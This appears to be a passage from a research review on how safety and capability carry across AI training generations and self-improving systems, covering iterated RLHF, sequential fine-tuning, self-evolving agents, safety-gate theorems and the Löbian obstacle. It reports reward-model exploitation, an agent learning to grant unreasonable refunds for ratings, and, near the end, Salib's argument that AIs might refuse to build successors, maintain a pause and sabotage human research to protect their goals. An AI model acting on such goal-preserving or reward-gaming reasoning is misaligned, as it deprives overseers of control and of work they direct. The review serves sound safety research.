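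The SafeChain stage cut the reasoning score by 11%. Three such losses in a row, with no gains in between, would leave about 70% of the original score. But the loss may not repeat, because the next safety stage would start from a different model and probably use different data. Gains are no easier to extrapolate. The full SafeChain cycle multiplied the reasoning score by 1.38, and three such cycles would raise it to 107%, which is impossible.

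### What each generation inherits

If developers train each generation from scratch, the capability each model loses to safety training doesn't carry over to the next. Losses can accumulate if developers instead continue from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, because it still contains any damage that training has not repaired.

A new model can also inherit traits from an old one through its training data. Quintin Pope, describing a research project on AI systems that improve other AI systems, gives the example of a model that filters its successor's training text. Suppose the model is slightly biased against some group of people and has to remove "factually implausible" passages. It removes a few too many favourable passages about the group, so the next model learns a stronger bias and filters more harshly. The same could happen with a writing style or a mild opinion.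 Pope considers this way of improving training data riskier than changes to a model's architecture, which rarely favour particular values. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how fast a bias would grow.

Excessive caution could spread in the same way if a model that refuses too often writes the training examples for its successor. But a successor can also become less cautious. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and concludes that distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, may systematically weaken safety. Developers can also carry over flaws in how they judge improvements. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that if they revise an automatic evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, each round may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots.

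### Four rounds of human feedback

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the clearest test of inherited weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes pairs of answers, people choose the better answer in each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long, the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls. Developers often respond by collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers and repeating the process.

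Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for the human judges, which let them measure "true" quality at every step. They compared three starting points for each new round:

- the original model, before any human feedback
- the model that the previous round produced
- a blend of the weights from before and after the previous round

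Restarting from the original model worked best. True quality rose each round, although the gains were small after the third. The runs that continued from the latest model exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then the model's answers were so uniform that it had little left to learn from. Blending improved steadily on average but never did as well as restarting, and the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover under it.

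This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after test on one model, because Wolf and colleagues changed only the starting point and got either steady improvement or stagnation. The damage was also far from a fixed percentage per round, so multiplying the first round's loss by four would not have predicted the stagnation.

Restarting discards whatever useful behaviour the model learned in earlier rounds, and Wolf and colleagues think this limits how much it could eventually gain. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all the earlier rounds, so the restarted models still inherited information from those rounds indirectly. The experiment used very small models and rewarded answers that people prefer in general, so it is better evidence about how inheritance works than about how much capability is lost to safety training.

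### One subject after another

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured safety directly. It trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, using about 5,000 examples for each. Each round continued from the last. The safety score averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is and how little bias it shows.

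| After training on | Safety, ordinary training | Safety, 10% safety data mixed in | Safety, SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary training, the safety losses grew over the first three rounds and then shrank, probably because little was left to lose. Guo and colleagues found a similar collapse after three rounds, regardless of the order in which they taught the first three subjects.

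SafeAnchor looks for the few directions in the model's weights that matter most for safe behaviour, about eight per layer, and removes most of each update's movement along them. It repeats the search after the model trains on each subject, because the important directions can shift. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, the model also gets a short round of safety training.

The loss of skill from the method did not build up over repeated rounds. Compared with ordinary training, the protected model's average score on its new subjects was 1.3 points lower after three rounds, 0.4 lower after four, and 1.1 higher after five. The last two differences are small enough to be mostly noise, but they show no sign of a growing loss. The loss of safety did accumulate, at about 2 points a round. If that rate held, the protected model would take about 24 rounds to lose as much safety as the unprotected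 one lost in three.

The protection could still reduce skill substantially in later rounds. A stricter version, which blocked all movement in the protected directions, lowered skill by 4.4 points after three rounds. Guo and colleagues also warn that a long enough sequence might use up the directions still free for learning. They saw no sign of this after five rounds, but if it happened, protecting safety would start to limit what the model could learn.

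### How developers repair forgotten skills

Developers of larger models run into the same kind of forgetting within a single model generation. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, says that training on different objectives in sequence can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier skills. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that carefully ordering the training stages reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it, and that skills drifted more as the number of training environments grew. In one stage, training on human feedback partly interfered with instruction following.

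Both developers added a repair stage based on distillation. They kept checkpoints that were strong at particular skills and used them as teachers. The final model writes its own answers, and the appropriate teacher scores them word by word. When the repair works, it reverses the accumulated loss, so the extra stage takes computing power and delays the model, but the final model is no less capable.

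The repair can also do damage. *ACLArena* (2026) argues that this form of distillation can make a model favor its most likely answers so strongly that it loses some of the teacher's ways of reasoning. The paper also studied agents that learned several kinds of task in sequence and found that each task moved the weights in a somewhat different direction, so some skills carried over and others weakened.

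OpenAI used a less demanding remedy for InstructGPT, mixing some old training data into each new round. Pope cites Meta researchers who preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks by replaying 1% of the old data. He adds that somebody has to choose which examples to keep, and that biases in those choices can grow from round to round. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) instead reduces forgetting by training on text close to what the model would write itself. This kind of training also protected reasoning in Xie and colleagues' safety experiments.

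*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the alignment tax as partly a case of forgetting. On that view, safety training harms other skills because it comes later and has a different goal, not because safety conflicts with skill. Remedies for forgetting should then also reduce the alignment tax.

### Running out of variety

Besides forgetting skills it already has, a model can lose variety in its attempts, which can prevent it from gaining new skills. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts produce at least one success 47% of the time. If the model keeps repeating a few approaches and the chance per attempt falls to 0.01%, 64 attempts produce a success only 0.6% of the time, and the model has almost nothing to learn from.

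*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model in training at first solved new questions faster than its base model, but then slowed down and eventually had solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of attempts. Becoming more certain on the questions it could already solve had also made its attempts at the unsolved ones more alike. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern, in which early gains in accuracy reduce the variety of a model's attempts, and this loss of variety blocks later gains.

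Variety does not always fall from one stage to the next, even though this looks like a ceiling. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three kinds of training. The version that learned to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety in the first stage, probably because only two teacher models wrote its training answers, while the other version lost 38%. Reinforcement learning then increased variety on most tasks in the reasoning version and reduced it further in the other. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

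Developers can also try to keep a model's answers varied over a long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested three ways of doing this, and all of them helped to some degree. But *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the loss of variety doesn't come from any particular algorithm, and that the classical remedies can make training unstable or limit how far the reward can rise.

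These experiments mostly concern training for capability, so they don't show that safety constraints reduce the variety of a model's answers. Some safety training might, for example if a thousand examples teach the model to answer many different questions with the same stock refusal. To test this, researchers could give one copy of a model safety training and leave another without it, then compare how much each gains from further reinforcement learning.

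### When agents learn from their own experience

Some AI agents improve themselves while they work, for example by saving notes on what succeeded. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful behaviour that results from this process. The paper covers agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

In the test where weights changed, two 7-billion-parameter models invented coding problems and trained on their own solutions for 200 steps. The researchers checked safety every ten steps and saw it decline gradually, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

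In a memory test, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model summarised its experience over three rounds of ordinary programming work. Afterwards, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. Each check used only ten questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but regular checks up to round 50 would have given no warning.

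Attempts to restore safety only partly worked. Safety training after the self-training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after self-improvement without showing that it, rather than chance or something else, caused the failures. This objection is reasonable for the self-trained models, since ordinary training on harmless text can also weaken safety. The effect of an agent's memory is easier to test, because researchers can remove the memory and leave everything else the same.

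Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents based on seven models gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven then carried out harmful requests more often. With GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful web requests rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with equally long instructions, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories, not their length, caused the increase. Notes about how to finish tasks apparently made the agents more inclined to act, even when they should have declined.

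Safety declined early, and no agent returned to its original level. Some runs of more than 800 steps continued to get worse. Storing examples of refusals largely prevented the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, losing part of what they had gained from experience. Because the models' weights never changed, a developer could also restore the original agent by deleting its memory, though this would delete everything useful in it.

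*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent that loses 1% of its safety in each generation, too little for most checks to detect, would lose about 40% over 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), but none of these experiments shows a constant rate of loss. Safety eroded gradually in one, collapsed after a single event in another, and fell quickly before levelling off in a third.

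### Revising answers over many cycles: SAHOO

Other systems keep improving a single answer. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) introduces safeguards for this process and tests them on 189 tasks, split equally between Python programming, grade-school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. In each of up to 20 cycles, Qwen3-8B produced an answer, and the system scored it against a reference solution, then prompted the model to fix the faults.

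The first safeguard is the Goal Drift Index, which measures how far the current answer has moved from the first one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each component is zero when nothing has changed. "Distribution" compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the original pattern, and "structure" covers features such as length and layout. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements of drift on a small set of practice tasks. If the components were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the index would be about 0.40, just under the 0.44 limit at which the process stops.

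The second safeguard checks each answer against fixed constraints. For example, code must have valid syntax and avoid forbidden libraries, and factual answers must not contain fabrications. If an answer breaks a constraint, the next prompt lists the violation with an instruction to correct it. If the answer satisfies none of the constraints, the process stops. A third safeguard estimates the risk that the next cycle will undo earlier gains.

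| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Relative gain | Average drift | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Capability and constraints conflicted only on the truthfulness questions. Of the 170 violations there, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence, and they were most common in the middle cycles. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that answers become more likely to contain invented facts as they become more fluent. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that invalid code is easy for a program to detect and for a model to fix, while subtle falsehoods are not.

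Sahoo and colleagues say an unguarded system would probably have drifted more, but they did not test one, so the study doesn't show how much the safeguards helped or what downsides they had. The index is also an odd measure of safety. Replacing a wrong first answer with a completely different correct one counts as a lot of drift, and a model that starts out misaligned and stays that way shows none.

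Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning that their quality stopped changing, and in another that 91.5% did. It defines a ratio of capability to alignment as the gain in quality divided by drift. The averages in its table give ratios of about 0.38 for programming, 0.35 for mathematics and 0.07 for truthfulness, but the paper reports 0.67, 0.67 and 0.60. The reported ratios make it look as if truthfulness gains only slightly less quality per unit of drift than the others. The paper's finding that early cycles are efficient and later ones bring more drift for each gain depends on this ratio, so that finding needs confirmation.

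SAHOO improves answers without changing the model's weights, so the same model began the 189th task as began the first. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research notes that refined outputs disappear when a task ends, whereas changes to an agent's tools or memory can accumulate indefinitely. SAHOO therefore shows how problems can arise over 20 revisions of one answer, but not whether they pass from one generation of models to the next.

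### Returning to an earlier version

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of inheritance that is easier to inspect, because each generation passes on a program. Language models repeatedly rewrote the part of an agent that checks permissions, mostly to make it more efficient. The original program checked permission before every protected action. A typical improvement stored the result and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed.

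This worked until the researchers changed the rules after four generations to let somebody withdraw a permission elsewhere without changing the version number. Of the 24 improved programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had written, 22 now allowed unauthorised actions, although all had passed every earlier test. The original program still worked correctly, but the improvements had carried forward an assumption that was harmless when the model made it.

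In a longer experiment with 48 lineages of programs, a system that ranked programs by their old test scores kept 22 unsafe ones in use through 100 rounds of editing, even though each of those lineages already contained a correct alternative. When the researchers updated the scores under the new rules, the system chose a fully correct program in all 48 lineages. In a 60-round comparison, three of the chosen programs were still unsafe on tests the system had never used, so updating the scores helped only with dangers that the scoring tests covered.

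The starting point mattered for repairs, as it had for Wolf and colleagues. Given the same failed programs, the language models restored safety more often by editing the original than by editing the failed version, though the size of the advantage varied between models. Returning to the original did not necessarily sacrifice the improvements. In the main experiment, lines in which every program had to pass the full set of tests ended with correct programs that still cut running costs by over 43% on average. That figure excludes the tests themselves, which a developer would have to run again in every generation.

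## Can a system keep improving behind a check that limits total risk?

A safety gate is a check that accepts or rejects each proposed modification of a system. The tests that every new permission-checking program had to pass were one such gate, and SAHOO's limit on drift was another. Even a very accurate gate becomes risky if developers use it often enough. With a 1% chance of error per step, the chance of at least one error is 63% after 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and over 99% after 500.

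To keep the total risk below some limit forever, a system must reduce its chance of error at each step fast enough. If the chance is 1%/n at step n, the expected number of errors still grows without bound, though slowly. If it is 1%/n², the expected number never exceeds 0.0165.

A developer can make a gate stricter by requiring a better test result, but the gate then also rejects more safe modifications. The false acceptance rate, δ, is the share of unsafe modifications that the gate accepts, and the true positive rate, TPR, is the share of safe modifications that it accepts. Suppose a test scores each modification, the scores of safe and unsafe modifications both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the safe ones score 1 point higher on average.

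| False acceptance rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |

Every tenfold cut in false acceptances costs roughly four fifths of the good modifications that the gate used to accept.

### Bounded risk and unlimited improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies what happens when this trade-off repeats indefinitely. Safe self-improvement, in Scrivens's definition, has to meet two conditions:

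δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first sum is the expected number of modifications the gate would accept if every proposal were unsafe. The second is the expected number it would accept if every proposal were safe. A gate can meet the first condition by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything.

Scrivens proves that a gate often can't meet both if it relies on test results that safe and unsafe modifications can share. The proof rests on a bound that holds at every step:

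TPR ≤ C · δ^β, with β between 0 and 1

The derivation is short. Let L(x) be the probability of test result x for a safe modification divided by its probability for an unsafe one. The TPR is then the average of L(x) over unsafe modifications, counting only the results that the gate accepts and treating the rest as zero. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives for any α above 1:

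TPR ≤ (average of L^α)^(1/α) · δ^(1 − 1/α)

The first factor depends on the test but not on where the developer sets the pass mark, so it is the constant C. The second factor is δ^β, with β = 1 − 1/α.

For the bell curves above, α = 3 gives a C of about 2.72 and a β of 2/3. If the false acceptance rate δ is 1%/n² at step n, the bound on the TPR shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/3), and the bounds sum to less than 0.46 over all steps. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average, however long it ran. The same argument works whenever δ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided C is finite for a large enough α.

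### The ceiling for a limited number of steps

Developers never take infinitely many steps, so Scrivens also works out the most that a gate can accept in N steps. Let B be the risk budget, meaning the sum of the false acceptance rates, and let Δ be the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. The best plan is to divide the budget equally, and the expected number of safe modifications accepted is then at most

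N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

Scrivens's most striking figure is that, over a million steps with B = 1 and Δ = 1, the gate accepts about 87 out of a million safe modifications. The false acceptance rate must average one in a million, and Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.753. Adding Δ gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is 0.0000872. A gate that could prove the safety of half of these modifications would accept 500,000.

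A budget of 1 also allows a lot of risk. If every proposal were unsafe, this gate would have a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

The formula gives a different impression for shorter runs and better tests:

| Steps | Risk budget | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 13 | 690 | 13,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 87 | 2,950 | 39,800 |

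The first row describes a company deciding whether to adopt each of its next ten models. With Δ = 1 it would accept about one safe model in ten, and with Δ = 3 about three in four. The limit theorem applies in both cases but barely matters over ten steps. The quality of the test determines whether the company makes progress.

If the pass mark is halfway between the averages, a test with Δ = 1 classifies 69% of modifications correctly and a test with Δ = 3 classifies 93%. Averaging nine independent tests with Δ = 1 gives one with Δ = 3. The combined test is still a gate and still obeys the theorem, as Scrivens points out, but over a million steps with B = 1 it could accept about 450 times as many safe modifications as a single test with Δ = 1. Real tests often miss the same problems, so combining nine of them would usually help less than this.

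### What the theorem leaves open

Scrivens's impossibility result covers risk schedules that fall like 1/n^p with p above 1. If δ falls only slightly faster than 1/n, for example as 1/(n ln² n), the best gate can meet both conditions. The number of accepted modifications then grows more and more slowly, but without limit.

The theorem also assumes that the test results of safe and unsafe modifications overlap and that their distributions stay the same. Scrivens lists several situations where the assumptions fail, such as a finite set of possible modifications or a system so far from danger that no proposal could make it unsafe. Scrivens also says an ordinary gate may be good enough for 100 steps or fewer with a generous risk budget.

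Both conditions concern the number of modifications, not their value. One accepted change to a training method could raise capability more than a thousand small adjustments would. A system could also accept infinitely many changes, each improving it half as much as the last, without its capability ever passing a fixed level.

A developer can relax the assumption of a fixed test by gathering more evidence at later steps. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate of this kind. It sets a limit on the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement, such as 5%, and gives each attempt part of that budget. For example, attempt k can have an error limit of α = 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these limits add up to 5% over an endless run. The gate then compares the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen questions, each scored between 0 and 1. If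 the true improvement is μ, the new version passes with a probability of at least 1 − β when the number of questions exceeds

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

(This α and β are error limits, unrelated to those in Scrivens's bound.)

Suppose the real improvement is 5 percentage points and the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting it. The formula requires about 9,500 questions at the first attempt, 20,100 at the hundredth and 39,800 at the millionth. Between the first attempt and the millionth, the error limit falls by a factor of 500 billion, but the required test grows only about fourfold. If the proposals include enough improvements of this size, the system can keep accepting them indefinitely without exceeding the total risk budget.

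Scrivens extends the impossibility theorem to tests that change over time, but only if the separation between safe and unsafe results stays below a fixed limit. As tests get longer, the separation eventually exceeds any such limit. Small improvements require much longer tests, however, because detecting a gain of half a point takes 100 times as many questions as detecting a gain of 5 points. The guarantee also covers only the score the developer chose, so it limits the risk of harm only if that score measures harm.

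Wu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on updates to medical prediction models had already found that approvals become harder as the error budget runs out. They also simulated 2,000 runs in which a program spent 40 rounds adjusting its settings for calculating integrals. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one adopted change that brought no improvement.

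### Eighteen gates that failed

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested gates on a 240-parameter neural network that steered a simulated robot past three obstacles. Each proposal made a small random change to every parameter, and about 19% of such changes left a safe network safe. The gates had to use the parameters alone to predict which changes were safe, without running the robot.

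All 18 gates failed Scrivens's two conditions. One that never updated its predictions accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another retrained itself every 50 steps but rejected everything after step 42. A deep network classified all its training examples correctly but still accepted unsafe changes nearly as often as safe ones. On a simulated running robot, all five gates tested accepted a larger share of unsafe changes than of safe ones.

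These gates performed only slightly better than chance. On three simulated robots, including the running one, Scrivens measured a Δ between 0.059 and 0.091, and a test with a Δ of 0.09 classifies only about 52% of changes correctly. The experiments show how hard it is to judge a network's safety from its parameters, but they provide little evidence about gates that test what a system does.

Scrivens also made artificial data with a larger Δ. At Δ = 2, the best gate accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. Scrivens counts this as a failure because the false acceptance rate stayed constant, so the total risk would grow without limit. According to the formula, with a stricter pass mark and a risk budget of 1, the gate could have accepted up to 95 safe changes in 500 steps.

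### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if the result is provably safe. It uses the same reasoning as the safely reachable set. If the current network keeps the robot at least a distance m from every obstacle, and moving the parameters by one unit shifts the robot's path by at most L, then every network inside a ball of radius m/L around the current one is safe. The gate accepts changes that stay inside this ball and rejects all others. If L is correct, its false acceptance rate is zero for the starting points and targets that Scrivens checked.

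The proof covers only very small changes. For the 240-parameter network, the gate accepted all 500 proposals when they were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the other gates. For proposals as large as those, its chance of accepting one was below one in a million. The ball also excludes many safe networks. In a test on the language model GPT-2, 92 of 100 changes outside the ball were safe as Scrivens measured it, by how well the model predicted text.

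A gate that stays inside one ball can meet both conditions by accepting infinitely many changes, but the system stays close to where it started. To go further, Scrivens runs the full safety test on the best network found so far and draws a new ball around it. Repeating this ten times improved the obstacle-avoiding robot's performance by about 10%. In the run Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050.

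A robot arm with obstacles in its workspace came closer to stalling. Its reward stopped rising after the sixth of ten rounds, and its margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 as it took ever smaller steps towards the edge of the safe region, like the learner on the dial. In one of five repetitions, the gate also accepted six unsafe changes because it relied on an estimate of L. The same arm did better without obstacles, and its margin nearly doubled. In that test, "safe" meant earning a reward above a set level, so gains in reward tended to widen the margin.

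Proven values of L quickly become too cautious as networks grow. The radius that Scrivens could prove safe fell from 0.009 for a network with 84 parameters to 0.00003 for one with 17,408. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens estimated L instead of proving it and trained about 1.3 million added parameters for 200 steps. The gate accepted 79% of the steps without a full safety test. The other 42 steps required the full test of ten harmful prompts, and the model passed every time.

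When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead of 10, the model failed 20 of 49 safety tests and was still unsafe at the end of training. Either the estimate of L was too low or training continued from models that had failed. Scrivens argues that the experiment was meant to validate the mechanism, not the safety test. But the mechanism only shows that a new model is close to one that passed, so it can't be more reliable than the test.

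### Gates that a program can exploit

A different impossibility result applies even when the gate can read every line of a proposed program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automatic gate that always reaches a decision cannot both accept every improvement and reject every other change for all possible programs.

The proof constructs a new program that runs the gate on its own code. The program gets a task wrong if the gate would accept it and right if the gate would reject it. Since the current program gets the task wrong, the gate makes a mistake either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove the problem, at least if the gate has to be right two thirds of the time on every program. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

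The result concerns the worst case and doesn't cover gates that consult a person. Moser and colleagues stress that useful gates remain possible. A gate can provide both guarantees if it evaluates a limited number of proposals and scores each one by what it does within a time limit. A program that runs the whole gate inside itself would then exceed the time limit and score zero.

The guarantees then apply only to the time-limited score, which can rise while true performance falls. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for the benchmark, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks. Every update met the gate's standard, and nobody tried to game the check. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would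 reveal the loss in this example.

### Machines that demand proof

The oldest detailed design for a gate of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code and its goal. It searches for a proof that a change to its code would be useful, and makes the change as soon as it finds the proof. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

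A change counts as useful only if making it is better than continuing to search for other changes. Schmidhuber therefore argues that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, because before making a change it must prove that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile. This guarantee depends on the machine's starting description. If that description is wrong about the world, or if the goal leaves out some kind of harm, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful.

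Moser and colleagues show that any gate that demands proof misses infinitely many real improvements, because some improvements have no proof in the machine's formal system. Schmidhuber defends the demand in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), arguing that if no provably useful change exists, "then humans will not find one either". However, engineers regularly adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove useful. Wu and colleagues point out that, in practice, the required model and proof are hard to write for a complex learning system. Their statistical gate doesn't need a proof, but it allows a small chance of error.

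### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that requires proof faces a further problem when it designs a successor that also requires proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

Suppose the first agent reasons in a formal system T, and its successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe. The first agent can't check all those actions in advance, because a more capable successor will think of actions the first agent hasn't. The first agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves in T is true.

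Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system T from proving that everything it proves is true. The theorem states that if T proves "if P has a proof in T, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T could prove that conditional for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

The first agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if T can prove that the weaker system's proofs are reliable. That successor can then approve only agents that reason in a still weaker system. Each generation can prove less than the one before, so it can also justify fewer improvements. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent's inability to trust a successor whose system is as strong as its own the Löbian obstacle. This obstacle could limit a line of agents even if every successor they wanted to build were safe.

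One proposed fix is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Escaping the theorem doesn't show that such an agent would trust its successors, so the paper looks for conditions under which it would.

Demski and colleagues studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face. They prove that an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent has made every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.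 A realistic agent has to work out some of its decisions later.

In the second version, the agent decides one situation at a time. The proof must also assume that these separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. They present their results as preliminary sketches.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, by preventing the system from changing the gate, the test data or the record of the error budget. No version has to rely on its successor's reasoning, because the same outside gate will check the successor's proposals too. The drawback is that the system can't improve the gate, so a developer who wants a better one has to justify the replacement separately.

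### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

The obstacle doesn't directly affect today's language models, which don't need a proof before they act. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on formal logic. If people have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals they can't control, an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. An AI that couldn't align its successor (give it the intended goals) would therefore decline to build it.

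Copying the first AI's original goal would not solve this, because training can instil a different goal from the one rewarded. In Salib's example, programmers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a failure and a rival for metal.

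An AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. If it recognises the risk first, it waits until it can align a successor. If it can improve itself before it recognises the risk, it improves until it recognises the risk and then stops. If it learns to align successors before it recognises the risk, it never has a reason to stop.

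Salib expects AI to be able to recognise the risk first, then to improve on the best AI, and only later to solve alignment, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", which would give people time to solve alignment themselves. He adds that AI systems might cooperate to maintain the pause, and might sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable. The short post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion about fast, misaligned self-improvement.

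The most common reply is that an AI could improve in many ways without putting its goals at risk, such as getting faster chips, gathering knowledge, running more copies of itself or training narrow tools. Salib answers in the paper that copies could become rivals if each one values only what it does itself. In replies to comments on the AI Alignment Forum, he agreed that some improvements are less risky but thought they were also less likely to transform what the AI can do. If he is wrong about the second point, the AI could far exceed human ability before the pause.

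An AI might also change itself gradually and keep a backup in case its goals shifted. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not restore the backup. This objection is weaker if the original AI keeps running and tests a modified copy in a closed environment, because the original can decide whether to release the copy.

Self-preservation can also make an AI less cautious. If an AI expects people to replace it soon with a system that doesn't share its goals, it may prefer to build a successor that shares most of them. And if some AI systems care less than others about preserving their goals, they would be the first to improve themselves. Even an AI that waited until it had solved alignment would protect people only during the wait, because it would then pass on its own goals, which might differ from people's.

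Salib's prediction has not had a fair test, because people still decide whether to build the next model. He reported that GPT-4 could already explain the argument, but later models have still done a large share of AI research work, including writing most of the code merged at Anthropic. Recognising the risk is evidently not enough to make a model refuse such work. To refuse, a model would also need goals of its own to protect and enough independence to act on them.

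## How far do waiting periods and compute limits set back later generations?

A safety gate can keep an unsafe model out of use permanently. A waiting period only delays when a new model, safe or unsafe, may help build its successors. A compute limit leaves all models available but reduces how much computing power researchers can use with them. Neither waiting periods nor compute limits require anyone to judge which models are too risky. Lifland expects that judgement to remain contested as long as the science of risk assessment stays in its current state.

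### The proposal and the experiment

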